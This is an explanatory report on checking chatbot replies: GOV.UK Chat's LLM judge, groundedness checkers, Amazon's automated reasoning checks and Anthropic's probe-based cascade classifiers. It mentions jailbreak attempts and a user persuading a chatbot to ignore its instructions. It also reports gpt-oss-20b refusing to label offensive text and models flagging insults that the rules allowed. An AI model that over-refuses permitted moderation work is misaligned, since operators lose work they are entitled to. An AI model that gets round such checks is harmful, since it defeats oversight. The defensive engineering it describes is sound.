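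The models often flagged insults that the gaming rules allowed. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the gaming rules. Dong and colleagues suspect that safety training leads models to react to offensive words even when the rules allow them. Part of the drop is probably due to the base rate, because far fewer texts break the gaming rules, and that alone lowers precision. The gaming rules allow general insults and immoral behaviour, which are the two most common kinds of violation in the collection and are both forbidden by the shopping rules.

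Scores were modest overall. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models tested, averaged an F1 of 0.61 across the four sets of rules. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its score to 0.66 and the average for six models by 0.03. The gain was largest under the programming forum's rules, at 0.07. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may adapt better.

Written reasoning gave mixed results here as well. It raised DeepSeek-v3.1's average from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. With reasoning, DeepSeek's average time per text rose from about 10 seconds to 70.

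Plain gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for more than 90% of the texts under three of the four sets of rules, apparently because its safety training made it refuse even to label offensive material. An operator who builds a check on a general-purpose model needs to decide in advance whether a reply passes or fails when the model gives no usable answer.

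## GOV.UK Chat and the general-purpose model as judge

The UK government uses a general-purpose model to check answers from its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat. The chatbot answers questions on subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, using only guidance from the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built the first prototype in July 2023. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the official launch in the GOV.UK phone app in May 2026.

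The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the check after red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. *Output guardrails* (2024), GDS's short record of the decision, explains that the tests exposed several problems the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the chatbot's instructions. A second call to a model gives the system another chance to catch a bad answer. If a user persuades the chatbot to ignore its instructions, the answer still has to pass this second call, which has different instructions and only one task.

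### One call or several

The record, dated July 2024, compares three designs:

| Design | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One call for each rule | Transparent and flexible | More tokens, delay and cost, and a risk of reaching the provider's usage limits |
| One call for all the rules | Fewer tokens, less delay and lower cost | Less transparent, and a complex prompt may fail |
| A model with extra training on synthetic examples | Accurate and tailored | A large training set, retraining and extra running costs |

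Suppose there are ten rules of 150 tokens each and a reply of 600 tokens. Ten separate calls process 10 × (150 + 600) = 7,500 tokens, because each call includes the whole reply. A single call with all ten rules processes 1,500 + 600 = 2,100 tokens. The ten calls can run at the same time, but the user has to wait for the slowest. If each call has a 2% chance of taking more than five seconds, and the delays are independent, about 18% of replies will take more than five seconds to check.

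Separate calls are easier to maintain. An engineer can reword the rule on politics without affecting the verdicts on personal data, whereas any edit to a single combined prompt might change any verdict. Engineers can also use a cheap model for the simple rules and a stronger one for the subtle rules. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard loses some accuracy when a prompt contains several policies, so a combined prompt might also be less accurate, though GDS was using a different model.

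GDS chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o after each answer. It had a deadline for a live pilot and wanted enough time to test the whole system. In its trials, the single call had good accuracy and used less time and fewer tokens than separate calls, although the record includes no figures. The team stopped after preliminary work on training GPT-3.5 for the task, accepting that it would have no proper comparison with a trained model.

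The team also had not studied whether the order of the rules in the prompt mattered, or which rules should take priority. It planned to focus particularly on false alarms, because they would limit what the chatbot could do for ordinary users. It considered missed bad answers acceptable in a closed pilot. That was reasonable when users were invited and knew they were testing an experiment, but it is less so now that anyone with the app can use the chatbot.

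### From a verdict to an action

GDS has since moved to Anthropic's Claude models, run on Amazon's Bedrock service, but it has kept the single call. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, updated in April 2026, describes a prompt with numbered rules, to which the model gives a very short answer. `False | None` means the reply is acceptable, and `True | "3, 4"` means it breaks rules 3 and 4.

The real rules are private. GDS's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the team published most of the program but withheld the prompts, partly because its tests showed the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. They also contain inflammatory examples of what the chatbot should not do. GDS does name some of the categories, including personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official transparency record from October 2025, adds that the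 check looks for advice in general and problems of language and tone.

An invented list could therefore have personal data as rule 1, illegal advice as rule 2, political rhetoric as rule 3 and advice to the user as rule 4. The reply that ends "please do consider voting for the Unity Party" would go through the check like this:

1. The program puts the four rules and the reply into a prompt and sends it to Claude.
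2. Claude should recognise both an appeal for votes and advice on what to do, and write `True | "3, 4"`.
3. The program finds "True" before the bar, so the reply fails. It looks up 3 and 4 in its own list and gets "political rhetoric" and "advice to the user".
4. The user sees an error message in place of the reply.

The reply about the refund should produce `True | "1"`, because it contains a card number, and the reply about the stuck Python process should produce `False | None`. GDS checks questions for personal data with regular expressions, which take less computation than a model. The program rejects a question if they match a phone number, email address or card number. GDS treats any run of sixteen digits as a card number, but a user whose question is rejected over a harmless number can remove the number and ask again.

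In 2024, GDS chose to show one general message after any failure, without naming the rule. Naming it would help an honest user rephrase the question, but would also help an attacker get around it.

The short verdict saves time because Claude writes only a few tokens, but it includes no reason or score. An engineer can investigate a strange verdict by pasting the prompt into Anthropic's testing tool and asking Claude to explain the verdict. The explanation comes from a new run of the model and may not be the reason for the original verdict. Without a score, GDS has no threshold to adjust, so if the check rejects too many good replies, the team has to reword the rules and test them again.

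The transparency record lists Claude Sonnet 4 as the only language model in the system, apart from one that turns text into numbers for searching. The judge was therefore probably the same model that wrote the answer, with different instructions. Claude could make the same mistake about what counts as advice when writing an answer and when checking it.

### When the verdict has the wrong form

A classifier always returns a number, but an LLM judge can return any text. It might write "The response is OK", or `True | "3 and 4"`, or `False | "3"`, which contradicts itself. If the program reading the verdict doesn't allow for such variation, it can make the wrong decision. For example, a program that rejects a reply only when the verdict begins with "True" will let a bad reply through if the judge writes "Here is my verdict: True".

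The safer method is to accept only the exact forms that the prompt asks for. This regular expression does that for GDS's format:

`^(False \| None|True \| "\d+(, \d+)*")$`

The `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text, so nothing may come before or after the verdict. `\|` matches an ordinary bar, while `|` alone means "or". The pattern accepts `True | "3, 4"` and rejects all the faulty examples above. It would also accept `True | "17"`, so the program must check that the list has a rule 17.

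NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* recommends treating an unusable verdict like a block, because nothing has checked the text. If 0.5% of verdicts are unusable, blocking those replies adds almost half a percentage point to the false-alarm rate, which is ten times the total flag rate that Anthropic reported for its newer check on Claude. Asking the judge a second time would reduce unusable verdicts to 0.0025% if the failures were independent. But a second attempt doesn't help when the provider's service is down, and a chatbot that blocks every unchecked reply then can't answer anyone.

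### What the pilots measured

GDS ran two public pilots before the launch. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. That version used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, according to GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). In the second, in October 2025, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the phone app, which used Claude. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports combined results from the two pilots, so its figures cover different models.

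Across both pilots, GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts, in which users tried to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer. If each attempt was one question, they made up about 1.9% of all questions. GDS reports that its safeguards stopped every attempt.

The result covers the whole system, and the output check is only its last layer. A separate call to a model checks each question for signs of a jailbreak. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) also describes a router, in which the model sorts questions into types such as greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions about guidance, and chooses a suitable response to each. The answering model can also refuse. GDS does not report how many of the 508 attempts reached the output check, so the check may have stopped most of them or hardly any.

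The count might also leave out jailbreaks that succeeded without GDS noticing. Even if it is complete, and each attempt had a 0.6% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 508 would fail. Determined experts may also do better than curious members of the public. The transparency record mentions tests by the government's AI Security Institute and a separate security review. Both found the chatbot resilient overall, but neither guaranteed that every jailbreak would fail.

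GDS's reports on the pilots give no false-alarm rate for the output check, although the 2024 record drew attention to it. The nearest published figure is the answer rate, which is now 88% for questions within the chatbot's scope. If GDS counts a blocked answer as unanswered, the check wrongly blocks answers to at most 12% of these questions. The true figure is probably far lower, because the 12% also includes questions that the router rejected or for which the system found no suitable guidance.

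GDS could probably measure how often the check wrongly fails an answer fairly easily, because it stores questions, answers and the details of each model response for 12 months. If the check had failed 1% of the 26,508 answers in the pilots, a few people could read and label all of the roughly 265 failed answers in a day or two. Measuring the miss rate would take more work, because reviewers would have to read a large sample of the answers that passed.

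### Three times to check a reply

GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer in the pilots. GDS does not say how much of that time the output check used. Users found the wait acceptable, but they were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers. Part of the wait comes from holding back the whole reply. According to the transparency record, the user receives an answer only after it has passed the check. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes the app's loading state, which shows users that an answer is on its way.

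An operator can also release the reply in pieces, checking each one first, or show the text immediately and check it afterwards. Suppose a chatbot writes a 600-token reply at 100 tokens a second, and each check takes one second. With these two methods, the program checks 200 tokens at a time while the chatbot continues writing.

| Timing | First words appear | Whole reply visible | If the first 200 tokens break a rule |
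|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply until checked | After 7 seconds | After 7 seconds | The user sees none of the reply |
| Release it in checked pieces | After 3 seconds | After 7 seconds | The user sees none of the reply |
| Check after release | Almost at once | After 6 seconds | The user has seen 300 tokens when the verdict arrives |

Checking and showing the reply in pieces lets the user start reading four seconds earlier without seeing text that has failed the check. But if the last piece fails, the user is left with two-thirds of an answer.

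Cloud providers document both kinds of streaming. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* covers Amazon's own filters on Bedrock. By default, these hold each piece of text until they have checked it. In asynchronous mode, they release it immediately, check it in the background and block whatever follows a violation. That mode can't mask sensitive information, so the user would see the full card number in the refund reply.

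Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar choice for OpenAI's models on its Azure service. With the asynchronous filter, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation. The reply recommending the Unity Party is only about 130 characters long, so a user could read all of it before the warning came. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the filter for copyrighted text stops the reply after the application has received nearly 1,000 characters.

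Microsoft recommends the default mode for public chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal programming tools, if the application can remove text already on the screen. In 2023, Microsoft allowed only approved customers to use that filter, but it is now open to all.

NVIDIA's toolkit has the opposite default and shows each piece before checking it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives timings for 20 requests to GPT-4o, in which the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The streaming runs used the default, so these figures do not show how much time streaming would save if each piece were checked before it was shown.

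GDS is considering streaming, which did well in its user tests, but says it would have to redesign some of its safeguards, without specifying which. The output check is an obvious candidate, because a judge that receives only part of a reply can misunderstand it. If a reply sets out one party's promises in its first 200 tokens and the rival's in the next 200, the first piece could look like political rhetoric even though the whole reply is balanced. NVIDIA's toolkit repeats the last 50 tokens of each piece at the start of the next check, so the second check covers tokens 151 to 400. This helps with a sentence that crosses the boundary, but not with the first piece, which the program judges before the rest exists.

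Checking a reply in pieces also loses part of the saving that led GDS to choose a single call. With ten rules of 150 tokens each, checking a 600-token reply in three pieces means sending the full list of rules three times. Including 100 tokens of overlap between the pieces, that comes to 3 × 1,500 + 600 + 100 = 5,200 tokens, compared with 2,100 for one check of the whole reply. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks each token as it is generated, would avoid the repetition, but it can't apply GDS's own rules.

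## Checking a support chatbot's answers against its sources

GOV.UK Chat's output check can find a card number or an appeal for votes by examining the answer alone. A wrong tax deadline is harder to catch because the answer may follow every rule, and only comparing it with the official guidance will reveal the error. A groundedness check therefore needs the source documents as well as the reply, and the reply passes only if the sources support every claim in it.

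A groundedness check tests whether the sources support a reply, not whether the reply is true, so it can pass an error copied from an outdated help page and fail a correct fact that the sources omit. The check is still useful, because an operator can correct a help page but has little control over what a model learned in training.

Unsupported claims, often called hallucinations, are much more common than abuse. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a public test by the company Vectara in which models summarise documents. In the October 2026 results, the latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%.

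### DoorDash's two layers

The American delivery company DoorDash has a support chatbot for Dashers, the independent contractors who deliver its orders. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. When a Dasher reports a problem, it summarises the conversation, searches for similar past cases, and puts the help articles that resolved them in the chatbot's prompt. Some answers still sounded right but differed from the articles. These errors often came from outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash in the model's training data, which can include discussions on sites such as Reddit and Quora.

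DoorDash first tested a sophisticated checking model, but it slowed the replies and used so many tokens that the cost was prohibitive. The company then built a cheaper check with two layers:

1. A program compares the reply with one short stretch of the help articles after another and measures how similar they are in meaning. A reply that closely matches an article passes.
2. Any other reply goes to an LLM judge, together with the articles and the conversation. The judge decides whether the reply is grounded, fits the conversation and complies with company policy, and it can give a reason to help engineers find the fault.

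A reply that fails the second layer does not reach the Dasher. The chatbot can write another, but that reply must be checked too. Because this takes time and few replies are bad, Jia and colleagues suggest handing these cases to a human agent instead.

The first layer can miss small errors. With its card number removed, the earlier refund reply reads, "Your refund will go to the card we have on file within five days." Suppose the shop's policy is "Refunds go to the card on file within 14 days of our receiving the return." A simple program that counts shared words, treating "refund" and "refunds" as the same, would find nine of the reply's fourteen words in the policy. Correcting "five" to "14" would raise the count only to ten. A correct paraphrase, "You'll have the money back in two weeks or less", shares only one of its ten words with the policy.

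DoorDash's program compares meanings, so it should handle the paraphrase better. But it would usually also rate two sentences as similar if they differ only in a number. If the wrong refund reply passed the first layer, the LLM judge would never examine it.

Jia and colleagues report that the system cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They do not give the original rates, explain how they counted, or report a miss rate or false-alarm rate. A 90% cut would matter far more if hallucinations fell from 10% of replies to 1% than if they fell from 1% to 0.1%. The false-alarm rate matters too, since a program that blocked nine replies in ten at random would also remove 90% of hallucinations. DoorDash's check is clearly much better than random blocking, because the chatbot still helps thousands of Dashers a day, but the published figures do not show how much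 better.

DoorDash later reported another 90% reduction, achieved by changing the chatbot's input. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that struggled with raw logs and sometimes suggested policies that did not exist. Engineers replaced the logs with a structured summary of each case. They tested dozens of versions on simulated conversations graded by an LLM judge, and the improvement held in live traffic. An operator whose check catches many ungrounded replies may therefore gain more from improving the chatbot's input than from making the check stricter.

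### Testing each claim

A more thorough method is to split the reply into claims and test each one against the source. A language model usually does the splitting. An entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text supports another, can then do the testing. With invented scores, the refund reply might produce this:

| Claim | Probability that the policy supports it | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
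|---|---|---|
| The refund will go to the card on file | 0.97 | Pass |
| The refund will arrive within five days | 0.08 | Fail |

Traditional entailment classifiers label each claim as supported, contradicted or neither. The second claim is "neither", since a refund due within 14 days might arrive within five. It still fails, because the shop has not promised five days. The whole reply should fail if any claim fails, because averaging the two scores would give 0.525 and let the error through.

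Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the GauntletScore system, found that checking the parts of a text separately helped when a long text contained one wrong detail. Their test used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims that people had compared with source documents. One subset pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of those summaries contain something unsupported. GauntletScore, which combines three models and checks each summary in parts, caught 33 of the 57. One of the three models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21.

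MiniCheck, a widely used entailment classifier with 770 million parameters, also seems to work better on single claims than on whole replies. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that applies it to one claim at a time. The developers tested it on 120 replies from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the unsupported words in language models' replies. Its AUC was 0.950 on answers to questions and about 0.71 and 0.72 on the collection's other two tasks. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave MiniCheck whole replies from the same collection, and its AUC was 0.663. Splitting replies into claims probably explains much of the difference, although 120 replies is a small sample.

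The drawback, as with checking sentence by sentence, is more false alarms. Averaged over the benchmark's eleven parts, GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported claims. If its errors were independent, a correct reply with four claims would pass only 45% of the time (0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45). Some parts of the benchmark are unusually hard, so the pass rate might be higher for a shop's chatbot, but a checker that accepts most supported claims can still block many correct replies.

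### Marking the unsupported words

A token classifier, such as the one built on ModernBERT in *LettuceDetect* (2025), finds the fault without splitting the reply. A program joins the source, the question and the reply into one text of up to 4,096 tokens, so the vector the encoder computes for "five" in the reply depends partly on "14" in the policy. The classifier then gives each token of the reply a probability of being unsupported, and neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a marked span.

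For the refund reply, the probabilities might be 0.02 for "file", 0.20 for "within", 0.96 for "five" and 0.81 for "days". The classifier would mark "five days", so an engineer could see which words are the problem. Deleting them would leave an unfinished sentence, so the chatbot should rewrite the reply.

An LLM judge can do the whole check in one call. Its prompt contains the policy, the reply and an instruction to list any claims that the policy does not support. The judge can also explain an error, for example by stating that the policy allows 14 days. However, it is a language model, like the chatbot it checks. Warne and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because answering a narrow yes-or-no question is much easier than acting as a support agent. They also compare the judge's verdicts with human labels and revise its prompt until the two agree well enough.

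*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) objects that a judge shares the chatbot's blind spots. If the search finds a convincing but wrong passage, both models may accept a false answer. A different kind of checker would not solve that problem, because any checker given only the wrong passage will find that it supports the answer.

An operator can catch some failed searches before the chatbot writes anything. *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (2025) describes encoders trained to detect whether the documents contain what is needed to answer the question. They were about as accurate as the best large language models, at as little as a thousandth of the cost. The chatbot can still add an error afterwards, so this step does not replace a check on the reply.

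### Small models against LLM judges

Rathmayr and colleagues, two of whom created LettuceDetect, compared several small checkers on 2,700 RAGTruth replies, about 35% of which contained unsupported content:

| Method | AUC | F1 (× 100) | Milliseconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, whole reply | 0.663 | 57.7 | 131, on an older processor |
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted as a judge | 0.661 | 23.9 | 41 |
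| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.864 | 79.2 | 81 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 3B | 0.879 | 73.8 | 60 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 76.3 | 198 |
| LettuceDetect and the 14B probe combined | 0.924 | 82.0 | At least 198 |

A probe normally uses the activations of the chatbot's own model, which an operator cannot get from a commercial service. Rathmayr and colleagues instead run the source, question and reply through a second, open model and apply the probe to that model's activations, so the method works with any chatbot. The small Qwen model was a poor judge when asked directly, mostly because it almost never reported a problem, but a probe on its activations did very well. The activations evidently contain information about groundedness that the model's verdicts do not reflect.

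Large judges do much better than the small Qwen model, but not clearly better than the best small checkers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Sol with five decision models. A decision model chooses from a fixed set of labels and gives a probability for each, but writes no text. On 2,675 RAGTruth replies, GPT-6 Sol and the two best decision models all had a balanced accuracy between 82.5% and 82.7%, but their errors were very different. The precision figures below assume that 10% of replies contain an unsupported claim, which is within the range of Vectara's results for the newest models.

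| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | Seconds per reply | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 70% | 0.34 | $0.34 |
| TypeSafe's Jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 38% | 0.28 | $0.83 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 27% | 2.00 | $41 |

If DoorDash sent every reply that failed the check to a human agent, agents would receive about 3,530 of every 10,000 replies with GPT-6 Sol, and 59 ungrounded replies would still reach Dashers. With Decider, agents would receive about 970, and 315 ungrounded replies would get through. The better choice depends on the cost of an agent's time and the harm of a wrong answer. The other three decision models had balanced accuracies of only 64% to 76%, so an operator can't assume that any cheap model will be accurate enough.

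LettuceDetect also compares well with GPT-6 Sol. Its F1 score is 79, and the error rates that Liu and colleagues report imply a score of about 76 for GPT-6 Sol on what appear to be almost the same replies. However, LettuceDetect was trained on other RAGTruth replies, which gives it an advantage on this test. *RAGognizer* (2026) tested how well LettuceDetect marks individual tokens and found that its AUC fell from 0.956 on RAGTruth questions to 0.610 and 0.690 on two other collections. An operator with unusual documents will probably need to train such a classifier on their own examples.

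A cheap decision model can also match an expensive judge's overall score on other material while letting more errors through. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for a chatbot company, compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact (*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, 2026). Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and Astra $8.93, but Jev wrongly accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%. A cascade that sent Astra only the claims Jev was less confident about cost a third as much as using Astra for everything, with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy, but sending the same share of claims at random did just as well.

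*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight LLM judges at checking whether cited sources support a text. The most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but price did not predict accuracy. When judging factual support, the judges erred mainly by rejecting correct citations, much as GPT-6 Sol often rejected grounded replies.

### Matching links and figures

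Rules can still catch some ungrounded content. A program can extract every web address from the reply and reject any that does not appear in the sources. This reliably catches invented links, because even one wrong character changes an address. The check doesn't show whether a genuine link leads to a page that answers the question.

Figures are harder to check. A program that converts number words to digits would correctly fail the refund reply, because the reply contains a 5 and the policy contains only a 14. But if the policy also allowed five days to report a damaged parcel, the 5 would match and the reply would pass. The program would also wrongly fail a reply that said "two weeks" unless it could convert weeks to days, and it would wrongly fail a correct total that the chatbot had calculated from two prices.

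GauntletScore includes a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. The rule decided the verdict on 136 of the 29,320 test claims, correctly rejecting 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejecting 107 supported ones. GauntletScore's models had already checked the claims and had probably caught most of the obvious wrong numbers. An operator who adds such a rule to a good classifier could use a mismatch to trigger a second check rather than block the reply.

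For the riskiest subjects, an operator can replace generated answers with fixed templates, whose wording staff can check once, in advance. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a support chatbot that writes answers to general questions from help articles. It answers requests to cancel a service, which carry high financial and legal risk, from a fixed template.

### Translating the policy into logic

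Many policies combine several conditions, so matching figures is not enough. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, translate such policies into formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the process, which would work like this for the shop:

1. Before the chatbot goes into use, a language model turns the policy into variables and rules. The 14-day limit could become `refundDays <= 14`, where `refundDays` is the number of days from the shop's receipt of the return to the refund.
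2. For each reply, several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims. The promise of a refund within five days becomes `refundDays <= 5`.
3. A solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold and the claim is true. It then looks for one in which they hold and the claim is false.

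| Reply | Case where the claim is true | Case where it is false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within five days" | 4 days | 10 days | Satisfiable: possible, but not guaranteed |
| "Within 20 days" | 4 days | None | Valid |
| "After at least 21 days" | None | 10 days | Invalid |

The wrong refund period is judged satisfiable, so an operator who blocks only invalid replies will miss it. The 20-day reply understates the shop's promise, but it is valid because any refund that arrives within 14 days also arrives within 20. If too few of the translations agree, the verdict is "translation ambiguous". The solver's logic is reliable, but the result is correct only if the language models translate both the policy and the reply correctly.

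The solver is most useful when conditions interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the example of a park with seasonal prices, a discount for older visitors and credits that cost less than their face value. A chatbot tells an older visitor that $35.40 is not enough to enter. This is wrong, because the visitor can get in for $35.34 by spending $9 on credits worth $15, even though using credits reduces the discount. The answer looks right because the price without credits is $35.75. Two of Anthropic's Claude models accepted it, but the solver found the exception.

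AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. The paper by An and colleagues reports a similar number for a measure they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

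The system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%. A program that failed every answer would score 100%. Amazon's system came rather close to doing so, since it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers. Its plain accuracy was 42.4%. Here are the results as detection and false-alarm rates, counting every verdict except "valid" as a failure:

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
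|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 98.2% | 85.1% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| LLM judge, three verdicts must agree | 94.6% | 67.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| MiniCheck | 65.1% | 15.6% |

An and colleagues accept the false alarms because the system is for regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do serious harm. No one had corrected the translated policies used in the test, and most of the wrong answers were made by mechanically altering correct ones, so real chatbot errors may be easier or harder to catch.

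In a test on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, several hours of human correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 62 answers, and people had used some of them while correcting the policy. A chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise its answers. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the system labelled valid from 9% to 46%.

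Each Automated Reasoning check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and every further round adds to the wait. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that the service supports only English and can't check a reply while it streams. The service returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the operator's own program has to handle any reply that fails.

A verdict of "valid" also covers only what the policy's variables can express. In AWS's example, a student claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may label the claim valid.

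## Anthropic's two-stage check on Claude's replies

Most of the checks described so far run the same model on every reply, so they use just as much computing power even when nearly every reply is harmless. Anthropic had this problem with the filters that stop its chatbot Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These filters should let through the replies about the refund, the Python process and the Unity Party, along with almost everything else Claude writes.

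Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden content, which permits a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. With Claude's help, it turned the list into a large set of invented prompts and replies, then translated and restyled them for variety. It used these to train two classifiers, one for users' prompts and one for Claude's replies. Both classifiers are language models, and running them added 23.7% to the computation Claude needed.

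Cunningham and colleagues then built three newer systems, each meant to improve on the one before. The first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks the prompt alone, then the prompt and reply together as the reply is generated. Seeing both helps because some replies are harmful only as answers to a particular question. But the exchange classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, is larger than the old reply classifier, so the new system needed 50% more computation than the old pair. The other two systems are cascades, designed to reduce computation.

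### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade, a cheap first stage examines everything and passes only some of it to a costlier second stage. DoorDash's support chatbot and OpenAI's Safety Reasoner use similar arrangements, and the idea is at least as old as Viola and Jones's work on detecting faces in photographs in 2001. Suppose the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *p* of exchanges. The average cost is

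cost = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

The cascade uses less compute than running the second stage on everything if *c*₁ is less than (1 − *p*) × *c*₂, the second-stage compute it avoids.

Anthropic's first cascade used a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second stage and an internal model about a third of the size and cost as its first. About 10% of exchanges went on to the second stage. If the second stage's cost, *c*₂, is 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of the cost of using the second stage alone. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore save little, since the cost would still be 0.33 if none went on.

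The first stage of the final system uses almost no compute, so the system's total compute depends almost entirely on *p*, the share of exchanges it passes to the second stage. It passes about 5.5% to a Haiku 4.5 classifier, which gives 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the roughly eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

Cascading explains only part of the savings. The first cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but cascading cut computation to 43%, a factor of only 2.3. The rest came from newer models and more efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated second stage with a threefold reduction, but 2.3 × 3 is 6.9, not 5.4, so some of these rounded figures must be imprecise.

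### A probe on Claude's activations

The nearly free first stage is a probe. For each token, it joins Claude's activations from every layer into one long list, ψ, and applies the same formula as the small toxicity classifiers:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · ψₜ + *b*)

Here *t* is the token's position in the exchange, *W* and *b* are the learned weights, and the sigmoid σ turns the total in brackets into a score. The probe uses numbers that Claude has already computed, whereas a toxicity classifier has to run its own encoder.

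Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how much less computation a probe needs with a model that has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer. A probe on that model has 188,416 weights, and each takes one multiplication and one addition, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

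Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average total over 16 consecutive tokens so that one token with an unusually high score wouldn't stop a harmless reply. Suppose one token has a total of 10 and the 15 before it have −3 each. That token alone would score above 0.999, but the average total is (10 − 45) / 16 ≈ −2.2, which gives a score of 0.10. A run of moderately high totals still gives a high score. If all 16 tokens have a total of 2, for example, the score is 0.88.

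In live use, the program replaces this with a running average, which it updates after every token:

new average = *a* × latest total + (1 − *a*) × old average

The constant *a* is between 0 and 1. A larger *a* makes the average react faster to new tokens. The program needs to store only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 totals.

The way a probe averages can matter a great deal. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that look for help with hacking in prompts to Google's Gemini. These are the results of three of them on very long prompts:

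| How the probe combines its scores | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest point of a short running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores over the whole prompt hides a short harmful passage. Taking the highest score catches the passage, but a long harmless text has many tokens that could score high by chance. The third probe is a more complex model that learns how much weight to give each token. Google drew on its experience with such designs for the probes it now runs on Gemini.

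### Learning from one label per exchange

Anthropic's training labels also cause a difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to score every token as it appears. If two replies had the same harmless opening and only one went on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the opening's score up for that reply and down for the other. The score would settle near 0.5 even though the opening is harmless.

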